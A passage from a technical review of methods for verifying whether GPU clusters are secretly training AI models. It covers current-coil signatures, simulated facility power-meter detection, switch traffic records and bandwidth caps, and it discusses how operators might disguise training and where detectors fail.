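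Kimpson also advises verifiers to leave a declared workload out of the reference on purpose and check that it sets off alarms. If it doesn't, something else may have raised the threshold.

### Two different questions

A classifier tests whether a GPU is training, while a signature check tests whether it is running what the operator declared. An alarm from a signature check therefore doesn't show that the GPU is training. Kimpson's check was correctly in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran undeclared non-AI calculations, whereas a classifier raised no alarm on the same recordings. The check's score doesn't identify training either, because hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

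An alarm also doesn't prove that the GPU produced a better model. The check flagged every window of a run that performed all the steps of training but discarded each weight update. Kimpson therefore compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish that anyone broke the rules. The operator might have updated its software or made an innocent mistake.

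The signature check is well suited to a cluster that the operator has promised to leave idle. The verifier has only one workload to record, and any other workload departs from the declaration, whether or not it is training. An alarm would justify an inspection even if no one yet knew what the GPUs were doing. The idle signature is unstable, which makes the check harder in practice, but a verifier could combine the coil with an ordinary power meter, which would easily register a GPU working at full load. Neither study recorded a suspended training job, so it is uncertain whether the coil could distinguish one from an empty GPU.

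A cluster that serves many models is a much harder case for the signature check. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the check flagged every prefill window as undeclared, even though the prefill and decode recordings came from the same model. One forest could accept prefill, decode and idling once it had examples of all three, so the verifier doesn't need a separate detector for each. But a commercial operator regularly adds models and changes its software, and any change that alters the current could require the inspectors to return. Scher and Thiergart hope that most chips will serve a small number of popular models. Kimpson tested only one model and can't say how quickly the recording work would grow with more.

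On such a cluster, "is this training?" is the more practical question, because the verifier doesn't need recordings of everything the operator may do. But the classifier can fail unpredictably on permitted work that wasn't in the data it was fitted to. Kimpson fitted two forests to Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and tested them on the new ones. Neither forest labelled any decode as training. The one fitted to disguised training caught all three training runs hidden beside inference, but also labelled 100% of the declared prefill as training. The one fitted only to undisguised work mislabelled just 2.4% of the prefill, but completely missed one of the three hidden runs. A verifier could not have known from the original data which result to expect. Some of these errors may come from the change of method, because Kimpson's equipment and features differed from Gargiulo and Kulp's. Kimpson's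 features reached only 90.8% accuracy on the original recordings.

The best classifier in Kimpson's tests was fitted to recordings of both training and declared work from the same GPU. Like the signature check, it flagged 100% of the windows in which training ran beside inference, but it raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of decode, where the signature check raised none. A classifier for a busy serving cluster would therefore probably need local recordings too, though perhaps not of every model.

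A third approach reverses the signature check by using training as the reference. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a machine-learning workshop paper, fitted a detector to the GPU's own power readings during training of Llama models. Training of Qwen, another family of language models, looked similar to the reference, while inference and training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, both looked different. The method might help confirm that an operator did the language-model training it declared. It is less suitable for showing that a cluster isn't training, because other kinds of training could differ from the reference as much as inference does.

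### From one GPU to a cluster

Both studies measured a single H200, so they can't show how much the current varies between individual chips or designs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier transferred to other GPU types, which suggests that the differences may be manageable, but it used slower readings of several quantities. Kimpson's results also come from a single model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest language models. The hardest disguise to detect already had a signature close to that of declared work. Its lowest score was 0.658, only 0.017 above the highest threshold produced by resampling the calibration recordings (0.641). A busier or more varied service could easily eliminate that margin.

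A large run would also pause to synchronise gradients between machines. These recordings contain no such pauses because each GPU trained alone. The pauses might make large runs easier to recognise, but some operators steady their power with throwaway calculations, which would fill the pauses and perhaps hide the optimiser update too. Neither study tested this.

In most large training clusters, the GPUs sit on shared boards rather than on plug-in cards like the H200 in these experiments, so each GPU may have no separate cable for a coil to enclose. A flexible coil can fit around the metal bars that carry power to a whole rack or server, but it would record the combined current of several GPUs. Nobody has shown that one coil could detect training on a single GPU among several that are serving customers.

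Cost should be less of an obstacle. Rahman budgets $150 for a Rogowski coil in *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a Manifund funding proposal for follow-up experiments on a six-GPU machine. At that price, one coil for each of 10,000 GPUs would cost $1.5 million, far less than the GPUs, though recorders, seals and inspectors would add to the cost. The proposal also includes magnetic sensors, microphones and a thermal camera. With these in use, an operator trying to disguise training would have to reproduce the heat, sound and magnetic field of the declared work as well as its current.

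## Simulated detection of training from a facility power meter

A meter on a data centre's main supply would be much easier to install than a coil around every GPU's cable, but it would record only the site's total power, perhaps ten times a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues asked whether such a meter could be used to detect a large training run. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated one.

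The method relies on the rhythm that synchronised training gives to a site's power draw. A spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. A training run that takes one step per second produces a narrow peak, called a line, at 1 Hz. Serving also makes power vary from second to second, but without a fixed rhythm, so the variation spreads over many frequencies. In the simulation, serving produced more variation than training between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, but its spectrum had only about a tenth as much contrast.

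### The simulated site

The training half of the simulation uses a model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), a study of whether AI data centres could destabilise the grid. In the model, computation fills 55–80% of each training step, and power then drops by about 30% while the GPUs synchronise. Step length varies randomly by about 10%. Ko and Zhu chose these values from published measurements. The size of the drop is plausible because it falls within the range Microsoft measured on single servers.

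One dominant job accounts for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the other 10%. In the honest version of the site, inference serving replaces the dominant job.

Ko and Zhu didn't model serving, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own simulation of it. It combines a constant load, random variation between 0.1 and 4 Hz to represent decode, and brief pulses to represent prefill. The strength of the random variation also changes slowly, to represent models that send each token to only a few of their specialised parts. In these models, the work per step depends on what users are asking.

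The rhythm of the dominant run also drifts, as slow GPUs and network links hold up the others. According to earlier studies that the paper cites, such slowdowns can cut a run's speed by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours, and temperature changes it by another 1–2% over a day. The simulation updates the rhythm at every step:

next deviation = 0.98 × current deviation + a small random change.

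The factor of 0.98 pulls the rhythm back to its usual rate over roughly 50 steps. The researchers measure drift by its standard deviation. With a drift of 0.1 Hz, a run that averages one step a second spends about two thirds of its time between 0.9 and 1.1 steps a second.

### Following a line that moves

The detector classifies each five-minute window, which contains 6,000 readings at 20 a second. It splits the window into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping half of the one before, and computes a spectrum for each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, so the band from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz contains 23 frequency bins.

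Next, the detector compares each bin with the rest of its own frame:

contrast = ln(variation in the bin / median variation across the 23 bins).

A bin with a typical amount of variation has a contrast of 0, and one with 7.4 times as much has a contrast of 2. Because each frame has its own median, a slow rise in the site's total power doesn't look like a line.

The detector then looks for a path through the 36 frames, with one bin in each, that stays on high-contrast bins without jumping around. Its score is

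V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ].

N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the path's bin in frame j, and L is the contrast of that bin. The second sum counts how many bins the path crosses between frames, and the penalty λ is 1 per bin. V is the score of the highest-scoring path.

A path that follows a line with a contrast of 2 through all 36 frames and shifts by one bin three times scores (36 × 2 − 3) / 36 = 1.92. Without the penalty, the path could jump to the highest bin in every frame, so random noise would also score well. An infinite penalty would keep the path from moving at all, and the detector would lose any run that drifted. A penalty of 1 lets the path follow a drift of about one bin per frame, or 0.008 Hz per second, if the line is strong enough to outweigh the penalty.

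The detector uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the best of about 10⁴⁹ possible paths in fewer than 20,000 comparisons. The algorithm works through the frames in order and keeps only the best path into each bin.

A site that is only serving also has a best path, since some bins are always higher than others by chance. In one example this path scored 0.73. The researchers set the threshold at about 0.91, a score that only 1% of simulated honest windows exceeded.

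| Drift in the run's rhythm | Detection by the path tracker | Detection by the better fixed-frequency test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |
| 1.5 Hz | 96% | – |

The fixed-frequency test in the table searches for a single high peak in the spectrum of the whole window. When the rhythm drifts, the peak spreads over neighbouring frequencies and disappears into the background. A second fixed test needs the pulses to stay in time with one another for the full five minutes, and it never detected more than 3% of windows. Even without drift, the random 10% variation in step length widens a 1 Hz line to about

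2π × 0.1² × 1 Hz ≈ 0.063 Hz,

more than twice the width that this test can handle.

The researchers also approximated the best possible test, using the exact average spectra of both kinds of site. This test detected every run at every level of drift, so the tracker's few misses come from its method rather than a lack of evidence in the data.

The false-alarm rate is less certain than it appears in the table. The team set each threshold so that no more than two of 200 honest windows exceeded it. With so few windows, the true rate could be between about 0.3% and 3.6%.

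### The meter it needs

The tracker worked well if the meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each one over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% with 20 readings a second, each averaged over one second.

Averaging matters because it can cancel the rhythm completely. If a meter averages over τ seconds, the share of a swing at frequency f that survives is

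|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|.

For a 1 Hz rhythm, this gives 64% with a half-second average and 0% with a one-second average, because each one-second reading covers exactly one high phase and one low phase.

Two readings a second can correctly capture only rhythms up to 1 Hz. A faster rhythm shows up at a false, lower frequency, so a run at 1.4 steps a second produces a line at 0.6 Hz. This does no harm in the simulation, because the tracker only needs to find a line. But many meters filter out fast variations to prevent such false signals, and the filter would also remove the line. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second, twice the top of the search band.

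Grid companies already own instruments that are fast enough. Phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current on transmission lines, typically report 30 or 60 times a second. NASPI, a North American group that promotes their use, describes them as widely deployed for detecting oscillations of about 0.1–2 Hz. A verifier would still need a unit that the operator couldn't tamper with, on a line that supplies only the site being checked.

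Equipment between the GPUs and the meter may also weaken the rhythm. When the simulated supply removed half of the swing around a particular frequency, detection fell by at most 2 percentage points. Removing 90–100% of the swing at 1.0–1.2 Hz cut detection to 45–63%.

### From five minutes to a whole run

A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for a verifier that checks a site continuously, because 288 windows a day would produce about three false alarms. If the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁸, or about 94%. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into a single verdict for the whole run.

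They first compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated honest windows and calculate a p-value:

p = (1 + number of honest windows that scored at least as high) / 5,001.

A small p means an honest site would rarely produce such a high score. The test then converts p into a multiplier, e = 1/(2√p), and multiplies the values of e from all windows so far. It raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

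| Share of honest windows that score at least as high (p) | Multiplier (e) |
|---|---|
| 0.02% (none of the 5,000) | 35.4 |
| 1% | 5 |
| 25% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0.5 |

The calculation works like a series of bets that the operator is being dishonest. If the site is honest, every p between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bets are fair. Someone who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000 dollars. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below 0.1%, however long the verifier watches and whenever they choose to stop. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest operation, which is consistent with that limit.

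An obvious training run would trigger the test quickly. Two windows that both scored higher than all 5,000 honest windows would give 35.4² ≈ 1,250, enough for an alarm after ten minutes. The detector might therefore give an early warning if the operator resumed a paused run, even though the run leaves no line while it is paused.

The 0.1% limit holds only if an honest site's high scores are scattered at random, and they may not be. For example, if a permitted service looks slightly like training, so that every window has a p-value of 5%, each window multiplies the product by 2.24 and the alarm sounds after nine windows, or 45 minutes. Any service whose windows all scored in the top quarter of honest windows would eventually trigger it. A verifier would therefore have to calibrate the test on the site's own permitted work.

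### Results against a concealing operator

Kimpson and colleagues assume that an operator trying to hide training knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification. They tested eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, for a total of 46 cases. The tracker detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of them, whereas the fixed-frequency tests missed up to 88% of windows under some disguises.

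Only disguises that made the training steps very irregular had much effect on the tracker. The strongest hid 73% of five-minute windows. The run-level test flagged 44% of these disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It would not have caught most of the remaining 13% even with unlimited time, because their scores were too close to those of an honest site for their product to grow.

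This disguise doesn't slow the GPUs down, but the model learns less from each token. When the researchers trained a language model with 30 million weights, the disguised run needed 93% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same result, or 81% more after they tuned the settings of both runs. At 93% more compute, a three-month run would take almost six months on the same hardware.

The cost estimate comes from a model more than ten thousand times smaller than the largest ones, and nobody has checked whether it holds at their scale. The 87% figure may also be too favourable to the verifier because it averages over runs with different rhythms, some much easier to hide than others. An operator that knows the detector could find out in advance how its own run would score.

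### Innocent loads with a similar rhythm

The detector responds to any steady rhythm in its band. To see how often permitted work might set it off, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't produce a trained model, including a power controller that switches back and forth, a repeating calculation unrelated to AI, and a serving system that receives its requests in regular bursts. They tested these loads on three classifiers more elaborate than V alone, which combined several measures of the rhythm or the shape of the power curve. All three labelled every load as training in at least 97% of windows.

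More sophisticated software can't solve this problem, because no program that reads only the power curve can distinguish two loads that produce the same curve. One of the five loads ran every part of training but discarded each weight update, so its curve was identical to that of real training.

Some ordinary kinds of inference might also be mistaken for training. Batch inference may repeat the same sequence of computation and data transfer for hours. Some operators also reserve a group of servers for prefill, and these can fall into a regular cycle when demand is high. A developer that stopped training and used the spare machines to test its finished models in bulk could therefore appear to be still training. Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026) note in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* that inference may involve fewer synchronised servers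 than training, so its power swings might be smaller. But V measures how far a line stands out from the rest of the spectrum, so a small swing on an otherwise steady site could still score highly.

The GPUs' power controllers also cause periodic swings in power draw. On a single A100, the researchers measured these swings at 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever the load varied, but not when the card was idle or under constant load. They should matter less in a large cluster, because the controllers aren't synchronised and their swings largely average out. With 10,000 GPUs, the swings would be 100 times weaker relative to the training signal than on a single card.

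Physicists searching for gravitational waves have a similar problem with lines from their own instruments, and they keep a list of known lines to ignore. A verifier could do the same for each site, but would need access to the hardware to compile the list and would have to keep it secret so that an operator couldn't use it to hide a training run.

Small permitted training jobs could also cause false alarms on a cluster that has mostly stopped work. In the simulation, a busy serving job always masked the eight small jobs. If that job ended too, their lines would be exposed, and the tracker would probably flag one of them even though the site was drawing little power. The verifier could rule out a large run by checking the total power, because a few small jobs can't account for most of a site's load. This check is much weaker on a busy site, since energy totals put only a loose limit on how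 much computation a run could have done.

### Training without a visible line

An operator can also train without producing a line that the meter can detect. The easiest way would be to put a large battery between the GPUs and the meter, which can flatten the load without slowing training. The operator pays for the equipment, wear and some lost energy, but the model learns as efficiently as before. The finding that hiding training makes it less efficient therefore applies only to changes in the training schedule.

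Many operators will smooth their power anyway, because of the effect on the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that Southern Company, a US utility, limits a site's power swings to 10 megawatts at any frequency between 0.1 and 5 Hz. Without smoothing, a synchronised run on 100,000 H100s could swing by more than twice that. Meeting the limit wouldn't necessarily hide the run, since the simulated tracker still worked well when the power supply removed half of the swing. But some sites will smooth their power much more than the limit requires, as Meta's already does.

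The verifier could move its meter to the GPU side of the battery or put one on the battery itself. To flatten the load, the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps, so its power flow contains the line. This works for one large battery that serves a building or a row of racks. If every rack has its own battery, the verifier needs many more meters, much closer to the chips.

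The detector may also miss a large run because its steps are too slow, even if the operator isn't trying to hide it. The tracker searches from 0.3 Hz upwards, which corresponds to steps of 3.3 seconds or less. Meta's 20-second steps are at 0.05 Hz, and the 6.2-second steps of Llama 3.1 are at 0.16 Hz. Choukse and colleagues found that power drops can recur from once a second to once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. The largest runs, which matter most to a verifier, may therefore be the most likely to fall below the tracker's frequency range.

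Kimpson and colleagues say that a verifier could extend the band to lower frequencies by using longer frames. At 0.05 Hz, a 16-second frame is shorter than one step. To cover as many steps as at 1 Hz, the frames and windows would have to be 20 times longer, which means frames of more than five minutes and windows of 100 minutes. This is acceptable for a run that lasts months, but the researchers haven't tested whether the tracker would perform as well. Slow runs may also be easier to find because power that switches abruptly between two levels produces weaker lines at multiples of the step rate, called harmonics, and some of these may fall inside the band.

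In asynchronous training, groups of GPUs update the weights without waiting for one another, so their power doesn't rise and fall together. The researchers excluded such training from their main tests but gave the three classifiers a rough imitation of it, a run with strong drift and irregular timing. Detection ranged from 47% to 100%, but the classifier that caught every window also labelled all the innocent loads as training. Choukse and colleagues note that asynchronous training can make the model less accurate or slower to converge. But reinforcement learning already divides some runs into groups that work at different times, so a verifier can't assume that every important run will be synchronous.

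### Comparison with real sites

No one has tested the detector on a real data centre. Ko and Zhu reported that their simulated training power resembled public recordings and what data-centre engineers had seen, but they couldn't check it in detail because companies don't publish measurements of whole sites. The serving model has even less support, because Kimpson and colleagues derived it from how serving software schedules work and chose the size of the power variations themselves. The threshold depends on how the detector scores honest serving, so an error in the serving model would directly change the false-alarm rate.

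The serving model may wrongly favour the verifier because it treats the site as one large service whose power varies strongly. A real site would run many separate copies of an AI model, and their variations would partly cancel. With 1,000 independent copies, the variation relative to total power would be about 32 times smaller (√1,000 ≈ 32). The researchers intended strong variation to make training harder to find, but it also masks the small permitted jobs. On a quieter site, the lines from those jobs could stand out and raise the scores of honest windows.

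Other research on data-centre power has the same weakness. Cheerla reviewed 160 documents about how data centres and other large computing sites affect the grid, and found that nearly all simulations of power swings from AI work used artificial load patterns or ones derived from computer telemetry. None of the documents showed that a model of a particular data centre could correctly predict a measured grid disturbance that wasn't used to build the model.

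The most relevant field measurements come from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) analyses about a year of grid-side recordings from a data centre rated at 100 megawatts. In July 2025, after a nearby power line went out of service, operators noticed swings of 10–15 megawatts and suspected that the grid had become unstable. The longer record showed that the data centre was causing the swings and had been doing so before the outage.

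The site's rhythm changed several times during the year. It was 0.7 Hz in the first summer and 0.4 Hz for a period almost a year later, but most often it was 0.2 Hz. The 0.2 Hz line drifted continuously in December 2024 but stayed still in 2025. These recordings support the tracker's assumptions that a data centre can produce a clear line that survives all the equipment between the computers and the grid, and that the line can move. But the most common rhythm was below the tracker's band, so the tracker would have had to rely on harmonics to find it.

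Mishra and colleagues didn't establish what the computers were doing, so the recordings can't show whether an alarm from the tracker would have been correct. To test that, researchers need power recordings from a site whose jobs they know. Kimpson and colleagues plan a smaller version of this experiment, with several GPUs training together behind an external meter, but don't yet have the equipment.

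## Network traffic as evidence of training

A training cluster's power draw rises and falls rhythmically because its GPUs wait while they exchange gradients. A verifier could look for this exchange directly by measuring traffic on the network between the machines. Batteries and throwaway calculations can flatten a site's power draw, but they don't change how many bytes the machines have to send. Slow sampling is also less of a problem for traffic than for power, because a training GPU and a serving GPU can draw the same average power, while their average traffic can differ by a factor of many thousands.

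### Why copies of a model communicate during training

If a run trains K copies of the model, and g₁ to g_K are the gradients they compute, the simplest optimiser update is

new weights = old weights − learning rate × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K,

where the learning rate sets the size of the change. Adam and other common optimisers use a more complicated formula, but they also start from the average gradient. Every copy therefore needs the gradients of all the others before it can finish the step. Without the exchange, each copy would change its weights differently and the run would produce K separate models.

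A served model's weights stay fixed, so its copies have no weight updates to average. They only receive prompts and send answers, and text uses very little bandwidth.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimated the difference in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model with 671 billion weights. There is one gradient per weight, and each takes two bytes as a 16-bit number:

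671 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 terabytes per step.

Each copy sends about this much and receives about as much back. With a ten-second step, that averages 0.27 terabytes a second. For serving, they assumed a group of 72 GPUs, each handling 10,000 tokens a second, with each token compressed to two bytes:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 megabytes a second.

Training traffic is about 190,000 times as large. Both figures are rough, but even if each were wrong by a factor of ten in the direction that narrows the gap, training would still produce nearly 2,000 times as much traffic.

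The gradients also travel in bursts. AMD, which makes AI chips, describes GPUs all sending and receiving at once at the full speed of their network connections, for example 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second. If 72 GPUs hold one copy of DeepSeek-R1, each has to send about 19 gigabytes per step, which takes 0.4 seconds at that speed. Many training programs start sending gradients before the backward pass has finished, so a real burst may be longer and less sharp.

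### Training jobs in switch records

The switches that pass data between machines can record the sender, receiver, start time, duration and number of bytes of each transfer, but not the data itself. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) used such records to find training jobs on a cloud platform. The team, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, wanted to diagnose slow jobs whose owners wouldn't reveal how they had set them up.

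LLMPrism first groups GPUs that exchange data, so if GPU A communicates with B, and B with C, all three go in the same group. This can split one job into several groups, because traffic inside a server never reaches a switch. For example, the first GPU in each server may communicate across the network only with the first GPU in other servers, the second only with the second, and so on. LLMPrism therefore merges groups that cover exactly the same servers.

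Next, the program works out what each pair of GPUs is exchanging. Some pairs pass intermediate results from one part of the model to the next, in messages of equal size. Others synchronise gradients at the end of each step, and these larger exchanges usually consist of messages of several sizes. The program can also find where each step ends, because the gaps between messages are much longer there than within a step.

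LLMPrism used one minute of records to find 19 training jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, and the researchers confirmed the result with the colleagues running them. It correctly identified the type of exchange for every pair in five other jobs, each with 1,024 GPUs. It also reconstructed the timing of steps in a 1,024-GPU job to within 0.3% of the job's own logs. Huawei Cloud had been using the system in production since October 2024.

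All of this work was done on clusters used for training, and the paper reports no tests on serving traffic. The grouping step would also group machines serving a large model if they exchanged data. The results from the 19 jobs therefore show that switch records reveal which GPUs work together, but they don't give a detection or false-alarm rate for training on a cluster that also serves customers. The step timings are more promising for telling training from serving, because serving has no regular gradient synchronisation. But Jiang and colleagues had no reason to test whether any kind of serving would produce a similar pattern.

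The method also cannot find a job that fits inside one machine. This matters more as manufacturers connect more GPUs directly to each other. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack links 72 GPUs through its own internal network, so a job that stays within the rack may send almost nothing through the data centre's main switches.

A paused run doesn't exchange gradients, so its traffic looks much like that of an idle cluster. If the operator resumes the run, the machines load the checkpoint and then start exchanging gradients again. A one-minute traffic record would contain about three of Meta's 20-second steps, which would be enough to show which machines were communicating but would give little evidence of a regular rhythm.

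*Fingerprinting AI Applications and Phases in Edge-Assisted Distributed Learning and Inference*, by Oyaniyi, Mallik and colleagues, compared the traffic of training and inference on three small NVIDIA computers, one acting as a server and two as clients. In the training runs, the clients trained on their own data and sent their updated models to the server, which combined them. A classifier distinguished training from inference with 100% accuracy using only the amount, speed and timing of the traffic, so it would also have worked on encrypted data.

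But the researchers trained an image classifier and a model of human movement, and ran inference with a different model that finds objects in pictures. The traffic classifier could have learned to recognise the applications instead of the difference between training and inference. The small computers in the experiment also sent each other whole models at intervals and had little in common with a cluster of data-centre GPUs.

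### The two-server prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin made a more direct comparison on rented data-centre hardware. They used two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, connected by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds, and the researchers usually averaged the readings over five minutes.

For training, they fine-tuned two language models across both servers: Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, and a smaller Mixtral-family model. Each GPU held only part of the model, so the servers exchanged weights during the forward pass as well as gradients after the backward pass. For inference, they ran a language model with 70 billion weights, an image generator and a video generator.

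| Activity | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1–3 gigabytes a second |
| Low-communication training | Almost none, with spikes of 150–200 megabytes a second |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second |
| Text generation | About 10 kilobytes a second |

In the direct comparison, network traffic averaged about one gigabyte a second during training and about 10 kilobytes a second during text generation, a 100,000-fold difference. The counters were too slow to show the bursts within each training step, so training appeared as a flat line, but the average alone was enough to tell the two apart.

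The researchers proposed an alarm at one megabyte a second. They added a second at two gigabytes an hour because the first can miss short bursts that fall between readings. They chose these limits by looking at graphs of their own runs, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate for workloads they hadn't seen.

Image generation came close to the first limit while handling only one request every two seconds, so a service with twice as many requests could exceed it. A service that continuously sent 700 kilobytes a second, or about 2.5 gigabytes an hour, would exceed the second limit too. Video generation produced less traffic because each video took much longer to compute. Even the 72-GPU text service in the earlier estimate needs more than one megabyte a second. A verifier would therefore have to set the limit according to the size of the cluster and the kind of service.

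Loading a model also broke the limit. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and would take 39 hours to load over a one-megabyte-a-second connection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest exempting occasional bursts, or loading models through a separate server that the verifier trusts. A verifier could also tell loading from gradient synchronisation by the direction of traffic, since loading sends data one way and synchronisation sends it both ways.

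The operator could easily have falsified all these readings, because the monitoring program ran on the operator's own servers. The program also monitored only two of the channels through which data could travel. The prototype is good evidence that ordinary training and simple inference produce different traffic, but not that a verifier could rely on measurements from a hostile operator.

### When serving needs heavy traffic

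The prototype's language model fitted on a single server. Many commercial services spread one copy of a model over dozens of GPUs in several servers, and these GPUs communicate constantly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider it a major unknown whether such services produce enough traffic to be mistaken for training.

One likely source of heavy traffic is mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their specialised parts, or experts. If the experts are on different GPUs, the token's data has to travel to them and the results have to come back. DeepSeek-R1 represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers and sends it to eight experts in each of 58 layers. With two bytes per number, that can amount to

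7,168 × 58 × 8 × 2 bytes × 2 directions ≈ 13 megabytes per token.

At 10,000 tokens a second per GPU, expert traffic would be about 130 gigabytes a second per GPU. Gradient synchronisation, by the earlier estimate, needs only about 4 gigabytes a second per GPU when 72 GPUs hold one copy. The figure for expert traffic is an upper estimate, since some experts may be on the same GPU and operators can use numbers with fewer bits. Even so, a counter inside the group could register more traffic from honest serving than a counter between groups would register from gradient synchronisation.

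Some operators also run prefill and decode on separate servers. The prefill server then has to send its stored results for every token of the prompt. For Llama 2 70B, the language model that Sarbakysh and Moskvin served, those results consist of two lists of 1,024 numbers in each of 80 layers:

80 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33 megabytes per token.

A 1,000-token prompt would therefore require 330 megabytes, and prefill servers reading 10,000 tokens a second would send 3.3 gigabytes a second, slightly more than the training runs in the prototype produced. Newer models often store much less per token, but even a tenth of this amount would far exceed the proposed limit.

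Training and inference traffic might still follow different patterns. During inference, stored results travel mainly from prefill to decode servers as prompts arrive, while training sends gradients back and forth at the end of each step. Expert traffic is less helpful because mixture-of-experts models produce it during training too. The two-server prototype had neither separate prefill servers nor a model served across many machines, so its 100,000-fold gap doesn't apply to traffic within services that have either.

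A verifier can avoid much of this difficulty by measuring traffic at the edge of a complete serving group, where only prompts and answers have to pass. The group must be large enough to contain all the experts and both phases of serving. But a larger group can also train a larger model without sending anything across its edge.

### Capping the traffic

If serving needs so little traffic between groups, a verifier could limit the bandwidth between them instead of just monitoring it. GPUs within a group would keep their fast links, but the links between groups would be too slow for gradients. The cluster could still serve customers, but an operator that tried to train across several groups would spend most of its time waiting for gradients to arrive. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 as a "fixed set", a small set of chips that operators can't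 easily connect to others. Scher and Thiergart developed it further that year and suggested possible limits.

In the two-server prototype, ordinary training of the 8-billion-weight model sent over 10 terabytes between the servers. This takes about 83 minutes at the measured two gigabytes a second, but would take at least 116 days under a hard limit of one megabyte a second. The limit would work even if the verifier never looked at the readings, but the limiter has to be secure, and the operator must have no other connections between the machines.

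Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering company Amodo Design also built a prototype in 2026. It uses a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, to limit the traffic of each tray (a server unit in a rack). A limiter on a separate card needn't depend on the main server's software. The verifier would still have to make sure that the operator can't reprogram the card or bypass it with another cable.

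A cap needs only byte counts, so the traffic can stay encrypted and the verifier doesn't need to see prompts or model weights. Recording traffic to re-run the work later can show much more, but it requires the verifier to handle that data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such recordings with taps on every wire into and out of a cluster.

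Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a more elaborate bandwidth cap for whole data centres. The design divides the GPUs into "pods" of 72, each a single GB200 rack with 13.5 terabytes of GPU memory, and limits each pod's outside connection to one gigabit (125 megabytes) a second in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router sends every request to a randomly chosen pod, which makes it hard for a pod to pass data to a particular other pod. Cameras and inspections would guard against hidden connections. The company plans a test version but hasn't yet built the system or tried to defeat it.

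Lucid Computing chose the limit by estimating the traffic of a fully loaded pod. It assumes that a pod could read up to 450,000 tokens a second, which is 1.8 megabytes of plain text, or 5–6 megabytes with the extra data that network connections need. A service that receives many images might need 30–60 megabytes. The limit leaves room for both, but it would be about 20 times what a text service needs.

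To estimate the effect on training, the proposal considers a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times its own estimate of the size of today's largest models. Training such a model would need at least 480 terabytes of memory, more than 35 pods can hold, so each copy would have to span at least 36. With one byte per gradient, each pod would have to transfer about 3.3 terabytes per step:

3.3 terabytes / 125 megabytes a second ≈ 26,700 seconds, or over seven hours.

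The calculations in the same step would take only 9.3 seconds. Gradient synchronisation alone would therefore slow the run about 2,900-fold.

For training methods designed to reduce communication, the proposal gives a minimum slowdown of about 350 times. At a slowdown of 370 times, a run that would normally occupy 440 pods for three months would occupy 10,000 pods for about four years. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable generated this analysis, and no experiment has tested it. The analysis also includes slowdowns below its stated minimum, of about 140 times if two unproven techniques work and as little as 25 times if the operator can choose which pods share a router. Lucid Computing therefore recommends that an auditor regularly assign the pods at random.

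The system would burden honest operators. The software that lets a model search the web or run code would have to move outside the pods. Random routing would send successive messages in a conversation to different pods, so each pod would have to read the whole conversation again. Loading a six-terabyte model would take more than 13 hours per pod, unless the operator had a separate approved route for it. A developer that updated its models often would probably find the slow loading the most troublesome.

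The cap doesn't limit training inside a pod. The proposal estimates that training needs 8 to 16 bytes of memory per weight, so the GPU memory of one pod could hold the training state of a model with roughly 0.8 to 1.7 trillion weights, which is enough for DeepSeek-R1. But at the proposal's assumed speed of 2.88 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, a single pod would need about 11 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. An operator would have to combine many pods to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

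### Training with less communication

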